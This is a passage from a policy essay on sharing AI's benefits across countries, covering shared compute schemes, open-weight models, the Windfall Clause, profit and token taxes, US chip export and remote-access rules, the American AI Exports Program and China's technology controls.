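India's government has made more than 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) available as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Private operators supply many of them, and approved start-ups and researchers rent time at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

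At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India proposed a scheme for other countries too. Saurabh Garg, a senior official who led a working group on AI resources with Kenya and Egypt, presented MAITRI, a platform named after the Hindi word for friendship. It would offer shared access to compute, datasets and open models, and each country could adopt the parts it wanted. Participation is voluntary, so no country has to supply chips. New Kerala's *India AI Summit* (2026) reports that Garg's ministry also released a working report on opening up computing resources. Speakers at the launch called for demand aggregation, in which many small users combine their orders to get a better price.

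The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had recommended a firmer offer two months earlier. It suggested making India's national supercomputers the first hub of a public AI infrastructure that would give partner countries credits for computing time, host models in many languages and train officials. A researcher in Nairobi could plan a project around a fixed number of credits more easily than around a voluntary platform.

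Sharing computing power might not take many chips. Shikoh Gitau, who runs the African technology company Qhala, told the summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. About 285 chips running continuously, less than 1 per cent of India's pool, would supply the full 2.5 million hours. Even at $2 an hour, more than twice what Indian users pay, this would cost only $5 million a year. The estimate seems far too low to cover everything a continent of about 1.5 billion people could use. Gitau argues that demand should start from clearly defined uses, so the figure may include only projects that are nearly ready to begin.

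Other speakers doubted that chips were the main problem. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of suitable data, models and staff. Gitau's own research supports their doubts. Nigeria ranks highest for demand, but weak power supplies and institutions make it hard to invest there. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, asked whether developing countries should put computing ahead of basic needs such as energy.

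Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said that countries as far apart as India and Indonesia can't practically share computers because of delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Such delays are a serious problem when chips in different places must constantly exchange results during one training run. They matter much less to a researcher who sends a complete job to a distant data centre and collects the results the next morning. Laws that require data to stay in the country, which Seow also mentioned, are probably a bigger obstacle there.

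A computing pool owned by several countries needs rules for dividing its time. Connerly (2026), in *Compute as Power*, lists membership, contributions, allocation and disputes among the matters to settle, and warns that the largest contributors could otherwise dictate who gets what. If a country that supplies 70 per cent of the chips receives 70 per cent of the hours, the pool may be efficient, but it redistributes nothing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends giving priority to public-interest uses, with open criteria and independent review. *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), from the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, suggests that the G20 put a value on data and experts' time. A country without chips could then earn a share by contributing these instead.

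The T20 proposed a G20 agreement on compute governance in 2024, during Brazil's presidency. The Oxford initiative took up the subject in *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*, published on 24 September 2026. The timing was unlucky, because that same month the ministers at Chapel Hill adopted texts that don't mention the gap between countries as a problem. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 is the next realistic chance for an agreement.

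### Middle-sized countries building together

Building frontier AI jointly would be more ambitious than sharing computing time. Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that richer countries outside the United States and China could do it. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. A country without its own frontier models can either adopt foreign systems, whose owners might restrict the service or steal the country's data, or use less AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

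The blueprint has five parts:

- pool existing and planned computing centres
- attract leading researchers back from abroad
- combine specialised data and the work of cleaning and labelling it
- bet on research that doesn't depend on matching competitors' scale
- sell reliable systems to industries that need to trust them

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the plan, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so ten countries that split the cost equally would each pay a tenth. The cost of running the model grows with use, and each country can pay for its own use. Members would train the model together but run it separately, on computers that no foreign company could switch off. They would still depend on foreign chips to expand.

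The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing and plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. France's computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. This could help governments that don't want sensitive data to leave the country.

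The argument about talent is weaker. The plan's supporters say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include an Indian researcher who has worked in California for twenty years and may not want to leave.

The cost of staying at the leading edge is also rising fast. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a budget that is enough in 2026 must grow four- to twelvefold by 2028. Airbus, which supporters cite as a precedent, never faced costs that rose so quickly. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the plan quotes a warning that the window for action is closing.

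A third supplier would give poorer countries more choice, but they would share in the technology itself only if the members admitted them or published the model. Another frontier developer could also increase the competition that tempts companies to skip safety tests. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, suggest starting smaller. A few middle powers would jointly own compute, data and models and spend 36 months on pilots, for example in biosecurity monitoring. Before governments spend billions on such a project, the pilots would at least show whether they can run one.

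### Access to finished systems

Most people can benefit from an AI model without training one. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there, as Netflix does. But some companies were already losing money, and customers in rich countries could use a virtual private network to appear to be in a cheaper country. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan with tighter limits, starting in India in August 2025.

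Governments can also subsidise access to AI, and those that want to promote their own exporters have a commercial reason to do so. But between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised only about $8 million to help low- and middle-income countries buy American AI.

Donors can pay for applications that do one job, such as diagnosing crop disease. To encourage the development of tools that poor customers need but can't afford, donors could use an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product on agreed terms if somebody develops it. Dennis and colleagues consider such applications and basic digital infrastructure safe enough to fund immediately. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would use pooled money to acquire or develop AI for people the market serves badly.

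A company that provides its model online can cut off access at any time, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, had already urged the G7 to provide enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms. Suppliers would want an exception for misuse, and a government could stretch it to cover a political dispute. A required notice period of, say, six months might be easier to agree on, and it would give users such as hospitals time to switch systems before they lost service.

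Another possibility is to keep a guarded copy of the model in the recipient's country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a US-led allied project that could either serve foreign users directly or transfer its model to a licensed organisation in a member state. The licensee would serve local users, and an international agency could oversee the transfer. This would give the member state more control over the service, but the licensee would have to protect the weights from foreign spies.

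### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the model available to everyone at once, without having to choose or even know the recipients. A hospital can then train the model further on its own data while keeping its patient records on site.

Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which makes near-frontier AI available to anyone with enough compute. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep private. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their main services. Published weights can reach both ordinary people and armies in those countries.

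Open weights are useful because people can run and modify them freely, but that freedom also means the developer can't recall the model or monitor its use, as a company can when it runs the model itself. Users with fairly modest resources can train the safeguards out of a published model. The licence may forbid weapons work, but to enforce it someone has to identify the offender and find a court with jurisdiction. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help much, because anyone can keep the old file. If testers discover a year after release that a model gives real help with biological weapons, the developer can do nothing about the copies people already have.

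Recipients still depend partly on others. The largest models need several expensive chips, and a developer can keep its next model private, leaving users with one that gradually becomes outdated.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to open release, based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. This is more sensible than a general rule for or against openness, since many useful models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But developers cannot reverse a move towards greater openness, and the scheme affects only those who follow it. If an American company withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one six months later, the restriction has gained six months, which may be enough to repair some vulnerable software but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

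The Oxford initiative's framework includes non-proliferation, but its recommendations for New Delhi asked governments to commit to open-weight models. These proposals would conflict if governments extended the commitment to frontier models, but not if it covered only the small, efficient models that the initiative wanted India to prioritise. A small model that translates between Chichewa and English, for example, poses little danger.

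### Company profits and the Windfall Clause

Money gives recipients the most choice, since a country such as Malawi could spend it on AI, teachers or vaccines. It may also suit a donor that wants to keep its technological lead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power, though it notes that the distinction is not sharp. Cash mostly shares benefits, so it may not satisfy a government that wants to build AI or help set the rules.

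*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal of this kind. AI companies would promise, before any of them knew who would succeed, to give away part of any extreme profits for the good of humanity. The share would rise in brackets, as with an income tax, but the brackets would depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

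| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The full report from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, measures profit before income tax. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2,412 billion, up to 1 per cent of world product, it owes 1 per cent, or $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2,320 billion it owes 20 per cent, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

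The clause would raise very little money today. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion, and one with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $800 million. The proposal is insurance against a future in which a few companies earn a large share of the world's income.

Companies might sign because the promise has a low expected cost while success is unlikely. The paper supposes that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of making that $5 trillion and would then owe a fixed sum every year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, it puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, and at exactly 10 per cent it is closer to $1 billion.

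The same reasoning is the main legal defence of the clause. American courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company but later brought him more than $5.3 billion. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, however, finds several differences between English law and the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, that could make the clause hard to enforce in Britain.

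Signing the clause costs a company little, but keeping it could be very expensive if the company succeeds. The company would then have a strong motive to escape the clause and the money for good lawyers. It might, for example, move profits to a partner that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would solve some of this but concede that the clause can't stop a company determined to break its word. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that companies would keep such a promise. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

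The highest bracket might also discourage investment. If a company in that bracket earned a 20 per cent return on a project, a 25 per cent corporate tax would take 5 points and the clause another 10, leaving 5 per cent, which is less than many investors would accept. This would only affect a company whose profits exceed a tenth of world output, and a government might welcome slower growth in a company of that size.

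The paper does not specify how to divide the money, and the method greatly affects how much each person would receive. If all 193 UN members received equal shares of the $488 billion, Tuvalu would get about $250,000 for each of its roughly 10,000 people, and India would get less than $2 per person. If the money were divided equally among everyone now alive, each person would receive about $60. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $700. Sending the money directly to people avoids corrupt officials, but it also bypasses governments, which may object to foreigners deciding how to spend such large sums in their countries.

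### Taxes, shares and funds

Critics of the clause argue that governments should tax extreme profits and let voters decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but reply that a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and that most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it.

Some newer proposals have that second limitation. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how much of AI's profits a government must claim before it can afford large payments to its citizens. In the model, raising the government's share from a low level to about 33 per cent helps a great deal, while full nationalisation adds less. The government can collect its share through taxes or through public investments like those of Singapore and Abu Dhabi. The model also suggests that more competition among AI companies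 may be fairer but reduces the profits available to share.

These methods work best for a country with profitable AI companies or a large public investment fund. Ethiopia's government, for example, has no frontier company to tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) addresses this problem with a tax on use. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a government could charge a small amount for each. If the country where people use the AI collects the tax, Kenya could raise money from an American company's sales in Nairobi. However, the company might raise its Kenyan prices by the same amount, and Kenyans would then pay the tax.

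A global fund could reach countries that have little AI business to tax. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. It gives the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, as one model. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international version of an "AI growth bond", in which a public body would buy shares in AI and chip companies and distribute the dividends across countries. If AI raised those companies' profits while destroying jobs abroad, the dividends would presumably rise as more people needed them.

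Owning shares also makes the fund harder to undo. A parliament can cut an annual contribution in its next budget, as donors often do with aid, but a fund that owns shares can keep paying out after a donor loses interest. The fund would first need enough money to buy the shares, and AI companies are now very expensive.

### Will markets or donors do it?

Falling prices and the wide use of open models suggest that markets may spread AI without any of these schemes. But António Guterres warned in Shanghai in July 2026 that, without international cooperation, AI could widen global inequality, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

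The objection is strongest for chatbots, but people need the internet to use them, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47 per cent of city residents had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents. Markets have done much less to spread the means of building AI. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, about 75 per cent of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. Sales of AI also don't spread the income from it, since a customer in Kenya who pays for an American chatbot sends money to the United States.

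A harder objection is that donors won't pay. Most rich countries miss the UN aid target, and their voters may be even less willing to help foreign competitors in a strategic industry. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, find earlier schemes discouraging. Poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research but usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the rivalry between the United States and China to shape AI sharing, much as it has shaped foreign aid, and think sharing might make recipients more dependent.

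These objections are strongest against large transfers of money. Exporting countries have a commercial reason to finance digital infrastructure and access to their own companies' AI, though recipients then have to buy those products. Some useful help is also cheap, such as the computing time Gitau requested. Donors have also funded expensive programmes when the purpose was specific, such as Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries. A panel in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* discussed Gavi as a model for a global compute alliance. Compute would be harder to fund this way, because a vaccine has one use and donors can count the children who receive it.

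Some countries may be able to bargain for access and so rely less on donors. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so its government could demand better terms, including the means to build AI locally. Malawi is too small a market to do this alone, but it might get a better price by buying jointly with its neighbours.

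## How export rules decide who gets advanced AI

Malawi and its neighbours might get a better price by buying chips together, but anyone who sells them advanced chips must still comply with American export law. The law applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. The seller must establish whether the product is on the control list, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Depending on the answers, it may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce.

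### One data centre under the American rules

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to install 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Fortaleza and rent them to hospitals, universities and start-ups. The American list covers both advanced AI chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090), so ordering complete servers would not avoid the controls. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is well above the 4,800 at which the main control starts.

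On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries where the destination alone is enough to require a licence for chip exports. It cites a higher than normal risk of diversion, which means chips ending up with someone the United States intended to exclude.

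BIS also looks at where the buyer has its headquarters. A seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In the five added countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the seller files reports, so Amazon could import chips for a data centre there without a licence.

The Brazilian company has no such exemption, so the seller applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. BIS's agreement with Qatar, for example, sets requirements on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks. The seller and the data centre must also investigate whether anyone in China owns or controls their customers, even indirectly.

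The controls still apply after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the data centre needs a further licence if it gives Chinese AI companies access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or 38 per cent of the building's capacity. The owner can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over two sites that operate as one, and anyone who later buys the building must observe it too. A Chinese online shop could still rent more than this to recommend products to its customers, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems.

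| Owner and location | Licence to obtain the chips | Licence to rent over 12 million TPP to Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company in Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Brazil | No, but the seller must report | Yes |
| Kenyan company in Kenya | No | Yes |
| Chinese company in Kenya | Yes | Yes |

BIS can send officers to check whether chips are at their declared locations, and it can cut violators off from future supplies. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or stricter chip rules on it, so the Brazilian government has its own reason to monitor the building in Fortaleza.

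The threshold is very low by the standards of frontier AI, since each of the EU's planned gigafactories will have more than 100,000 chips. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H100s from each of many unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model but workable for running a finished one.

### From tiers to deals

In January 2025, Joe Biden's administration tried to write a single export rule for the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best chips and models to those willing to accept safety and security measures. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing.

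Most of the world was in the middle tier. Each of these countries had a cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027, though companies could exceed it if they met strict security standards. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year did not count towards the cap, but the data centre in Fortaleza would have been slightly too large for that exemption. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes how the rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

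One advantage of the tiers was that officials in a country such as Kenya could look up what they were allowed to buy, and the cap was probably far above what Kenyan companies could afford. But the middle tier also included Poland, a NATO member. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, published by From the New World, argues that restrictions on so many friendly countries hurt Americans much more than they hurt China. It adds that this was a bad time to make American technology harder to get, because developing countries were making decisions about AI infrastructure that would last for decades.

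Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements applied, that it would not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which older requirements had survived. One was the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that this requirement "remains fully in force", in the words of Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors there. BIS (2026) did not ask legitimate data centres to stop operating.

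Trump replaced the tiers partly with deals between governments. The latest, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), allows up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and American companies will operate the rest there. The total is about six times the old middle-tier cap, for a country of roughly three million people. A poor country could do worse under negotiated deals than under a general rule, because it has less to offer in return.

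The administration also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming refusal. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must, among other conditions, certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use.

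BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any chips were delivered. The Chinese government has discouraged its companies from relying on Nvidia, so the need for American permission may not have been the only obstacle.

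### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Before November, a Chinese company that could not import the newest chips could rent them in another country. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals, which it calls a "logical extension" of the controls on shipments. Data centres that already provide them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop. Officials approved many direct sales in the same year. They may have treated rentals more strictly because the sales involve older chips and are subject to conditions, whereas a rental could provide the newest chips without conditions.

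The administration may also have disagreed internally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) specifically states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which is also responsible for promoting American AI abroad.

Restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls on shipments. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is around a million chips.

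Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually releases a major model every six months, expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power under the new rule, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot may still get a licence, rent computing power below the rule's threshold or find chips in China.

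Z.AI's delay shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the rule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why the model was already late, though the source said the rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, whose new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match models about three to four times its size. The scarcity of chips may have encouraged this efficiency, which would make later controls less effective.

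Larger companies are slowing down too. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip controls. That is plausible for companies that need so much computing power, but companies also have a reason to blame a foreign government for delays they caused themselves.

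SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have already delayed or cancelled because of the rule. It expects Chinese companies to train more models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip costs $7.19 an hour, down 7 per cent since the end of October, according to The Business Times. If the price stays down, a Malaysian university that still has access to a local data centre could get more computing time for its money.

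### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department also helps American companies sell AI to countries it wants as customers. Its American AI Exports Program works in five steps, which the notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out:

1. Companies form a consortium under an American "anchor member". Foreign companies can join, but companies from countries of concern, such as China, cannot participate even as subcontractors.
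2. The consortium designs a full-stack export package covering hardware, data, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51 per cent of the model.
3. The department checks within 14 business days that the application is complete. It then consults the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and aims to decide within 60 days. It uses no scoring formula and has no limit on the number of packages.
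4. If the commerce secretary finds that the package serves the national interest, it receives a designation and joins a menu that American officials offer to foreign buyers.
5. When a buyer is interested, BIS can give the licence applications priority and officials can refer the parties to federal lenders. The designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications after the first round closed on 30 June. By 17 November the Commerce Department had chosen a first batch of 33, or about two in five, according to Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Under its timetable, the department would have decided on the last applications about two months earlier. From 30 November, companies could also apply to pursue a particular deal. A consortium for such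 a deal needs to supply only the layers that the deal requires, according to the department's *AI Consortia*.

The program could widen access to AI. A government with few specialists might find it easier to choose one working package than to assemble the parts itself. Priority licensing should also help a buyer in Brazil more now than it would have before November. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that export promotion can bring frontier AI to countries that would otherwise fall far behind, and force them to decide what role they want in the AI economy.

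But the department's criteria do not favour the countries in greatest need. An application is generally stronger if the target market has proven demand and American officials can influence a buyer who might choose technology from a country of concern. A rich country considering Huawei therefore fits better than a poor country that no supplier is pursuing. Training, energy and telecommunications are optional parts of an application, although weak power supplies and staff shortages are among the main obstacles to AI in Africa. Buyers must also find funding, and *America's AI Exports Program*, by the American think tank IFP, describes the program's financial resources as modest and nowhere near enough to support expansion everywhere.

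It is also uncertain how many sales the program will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft was already going to build a data centre in Jakarta, for example, including it in the program would give Indonesians nothing new. Comparing the program's prices, financing and delivery times with those of similar deals outside it would be a better test than counting designations.

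Some supporters openly want countries to depend on American technology. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* says that "the country with the largest ecosystem will win" and cites Nvidia as an example. Nvidia ties its chips to its own software, CUDA, which many researchers prefer. A customer who switches chips may therefore also have to rewrite programs and retrain staff. A government that buys all five layers from one consortium could face this problem in every layer.

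The notice lets customers buy part of a package instead of all of it, and in exceptional cases a local company can supply the model or most of the hardware in its home country. An American company can also build a package around a foreign open-weight model, but not a Chinese one. A Malawian team that had adapted a Chinese model to Chichewa would have to redo that work with another model to be included in an American package.

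CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, recommends that companies in the program use interoperable standards, so that buyers can upgrade without being tied to one vendor. It also suggests admitting companies from some American treaty allies on a reciprocal basis. This would make the program more useful to buyers who care about technological self-determination, but it would also reduce the dependence that some supporters count as a benefit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, speaks of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". The buyer's sovereignty depends heavily on details such as who can switch the system off.

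So the program can widen access while tying buyers to one supplier. A country with no advanced AI may reasonably accept some dependence to get it, but one that already has several suppliers gains less from a package and gives up more.

### Limits that companies set

AI companies also decide which countries to serve. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already excluded users in China, extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Like BIS, it decided that a customer's address didn't reliably show who would benefit. A person in an excluded country can sometimes get around a ban with a virtual private network, but a hospital or bank that needs a contract and reliable service usually cannot.

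In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. There is a good safety argument for this, because defenders need time to make repairs before attackers get the same tool. Other organisations also benefit, since a repair to an operating system protects a bank in Nairobi as well as one in New York. But if the Nairobi bank depends on software that isn't used elsewhere, it may have to wait for a general release before it can check that software with the model, while the selected organisations are already repairing theirs.

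The restriction worried people on both sides of the American-Chinese rivalry. Stan reported private fear in China of a model the country could not use. By August, European policymakers were debating their own access to American frontier models. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) predicts that the export program will affect both that debate and European efforts to depend less on foreign technology. European users had another reason to worry, because Anthropic's shutdown in June had cut off customers in allied countries too.

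AI companies can change their limits faster than governments can change the law. Anthropic can add a country or admit a new hospital in an afternoon, whereas BIS has to publish a rule and collect comments. But a customer refused by a company has less recourse than an exporter refused a licence. The Brazilian data centre's seller can read the conditions for a licence and reapply, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule. An AI company can decline a customer without explanation, and a foreign government may not know whether the reason was danger, American law or a shortage of computing power.

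### What restriction buys and who pays

People can support chip controls without believing that they will stop China. BIS argues that rented computing power can train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If controls delay such models by six months, governments and companies have that much longer to repair software and prepare for attacks. Controlling the data centre is also one of the few options left once chips leave the United States.

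The evidence for this argument is reasonably good on military intent and on delay. Chinese military units have sought AI based on DeepSeek's models, and several Chinese companies now report or expect slower development. There is much less evidence that the delay makes anyone safer, and it helps only if people use the time well. The leak of perhaps a million chips also suggests that determined buyers can get a good deal of hardware despite the rules.

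The controls also slow down people whom nobody considers dangerous. If Moonshot releases a major model every twelve months instead of every six, developers in Malawi who rely on its open-weight models will wait longer too. The same delay that improves security also harms poorer countries. It may well be justified for a model that could help an attacker build a biological weapon. It is harder to justify for a model used mainly for translation or teaching, but a data centre's owner can't easily tell which kind a customer is training.

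Critics also argue that export rules deepen inequality between countries. The exemption for American companies in Brazil and Southeast Asia supports this argument, because it gives foreign owners an advantage over local ones in building the data centres those countries need. Brazilians could still rent chips from an American company, so they would lose more income and control than access. The inequality will be small if BIS approves nearly all licences for companies without the exemption within weeks, but there is no record yet of how often it refuses them or how long it takes to decide.

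For the poorest countries, export controls are probably a minor obstacle. A company in Malawi needs no licence for a modest order, but it needs electricity, staff and money. Repealing every American control would help Malaysia far more than Malawi. The State Department has started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods, but PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes it as serving America's allies.

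Another objection is that restrictions create competitors. A Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia chips will buy from Huawei, which can use the income to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. The argument is sound, but Huawei's limited production has so far restricted this competition. Jeffrey Kessler, who then headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. Kessler had a policy to defend, but even if Huawei made twice his estimate, it would have had few chips to spare for Brazil or Kenya. The United States has since offered more than 200,000 chips to Qatar alone.

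### China's controls and exports

China's government also controls technology exports, using some of the same methods as the United States. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. This gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business, because TikTok depends on such an algorithm to choose which videos to show. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and some chipmaking equipment.

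China went further in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the requirement the next month, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. American officials criticised the requirement's reach, but the American rule on remote access has no minimum, so an American chip remains controlled even inside a foreign-made server. Both governments claim a right to decide what companies in third countries do with products that contain their technology.

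The Chinese government also favours openness for some products and security for others. Its 2025 plan calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, and Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download without applying for a licence, proving who owns their business or undergoing an inspection. A user in Malawi can therefore get these models on easier terms than an American company offers if it keeps its weights private, but has no guarantee that the Chinese developer will publish its next model.

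Chinese hardware is harder to obtain, partly because of American pressure. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could violate American export rules. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia's government still wanted a large data-centre industry, which it mostly had to build with American chips. Since November 2026 Malaysian companies have needed American licences for those chips as well.

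## Trading access for safety commitments

A Malaysian company that wants American chips already has to make promises, mainly to keep computing power from Chinese AI companies. Several researchers have proposed a broader exchange aimed at safety, in which frontier states would share AI's benefits with other countries that accept common safety rules or give up the riskiest development.

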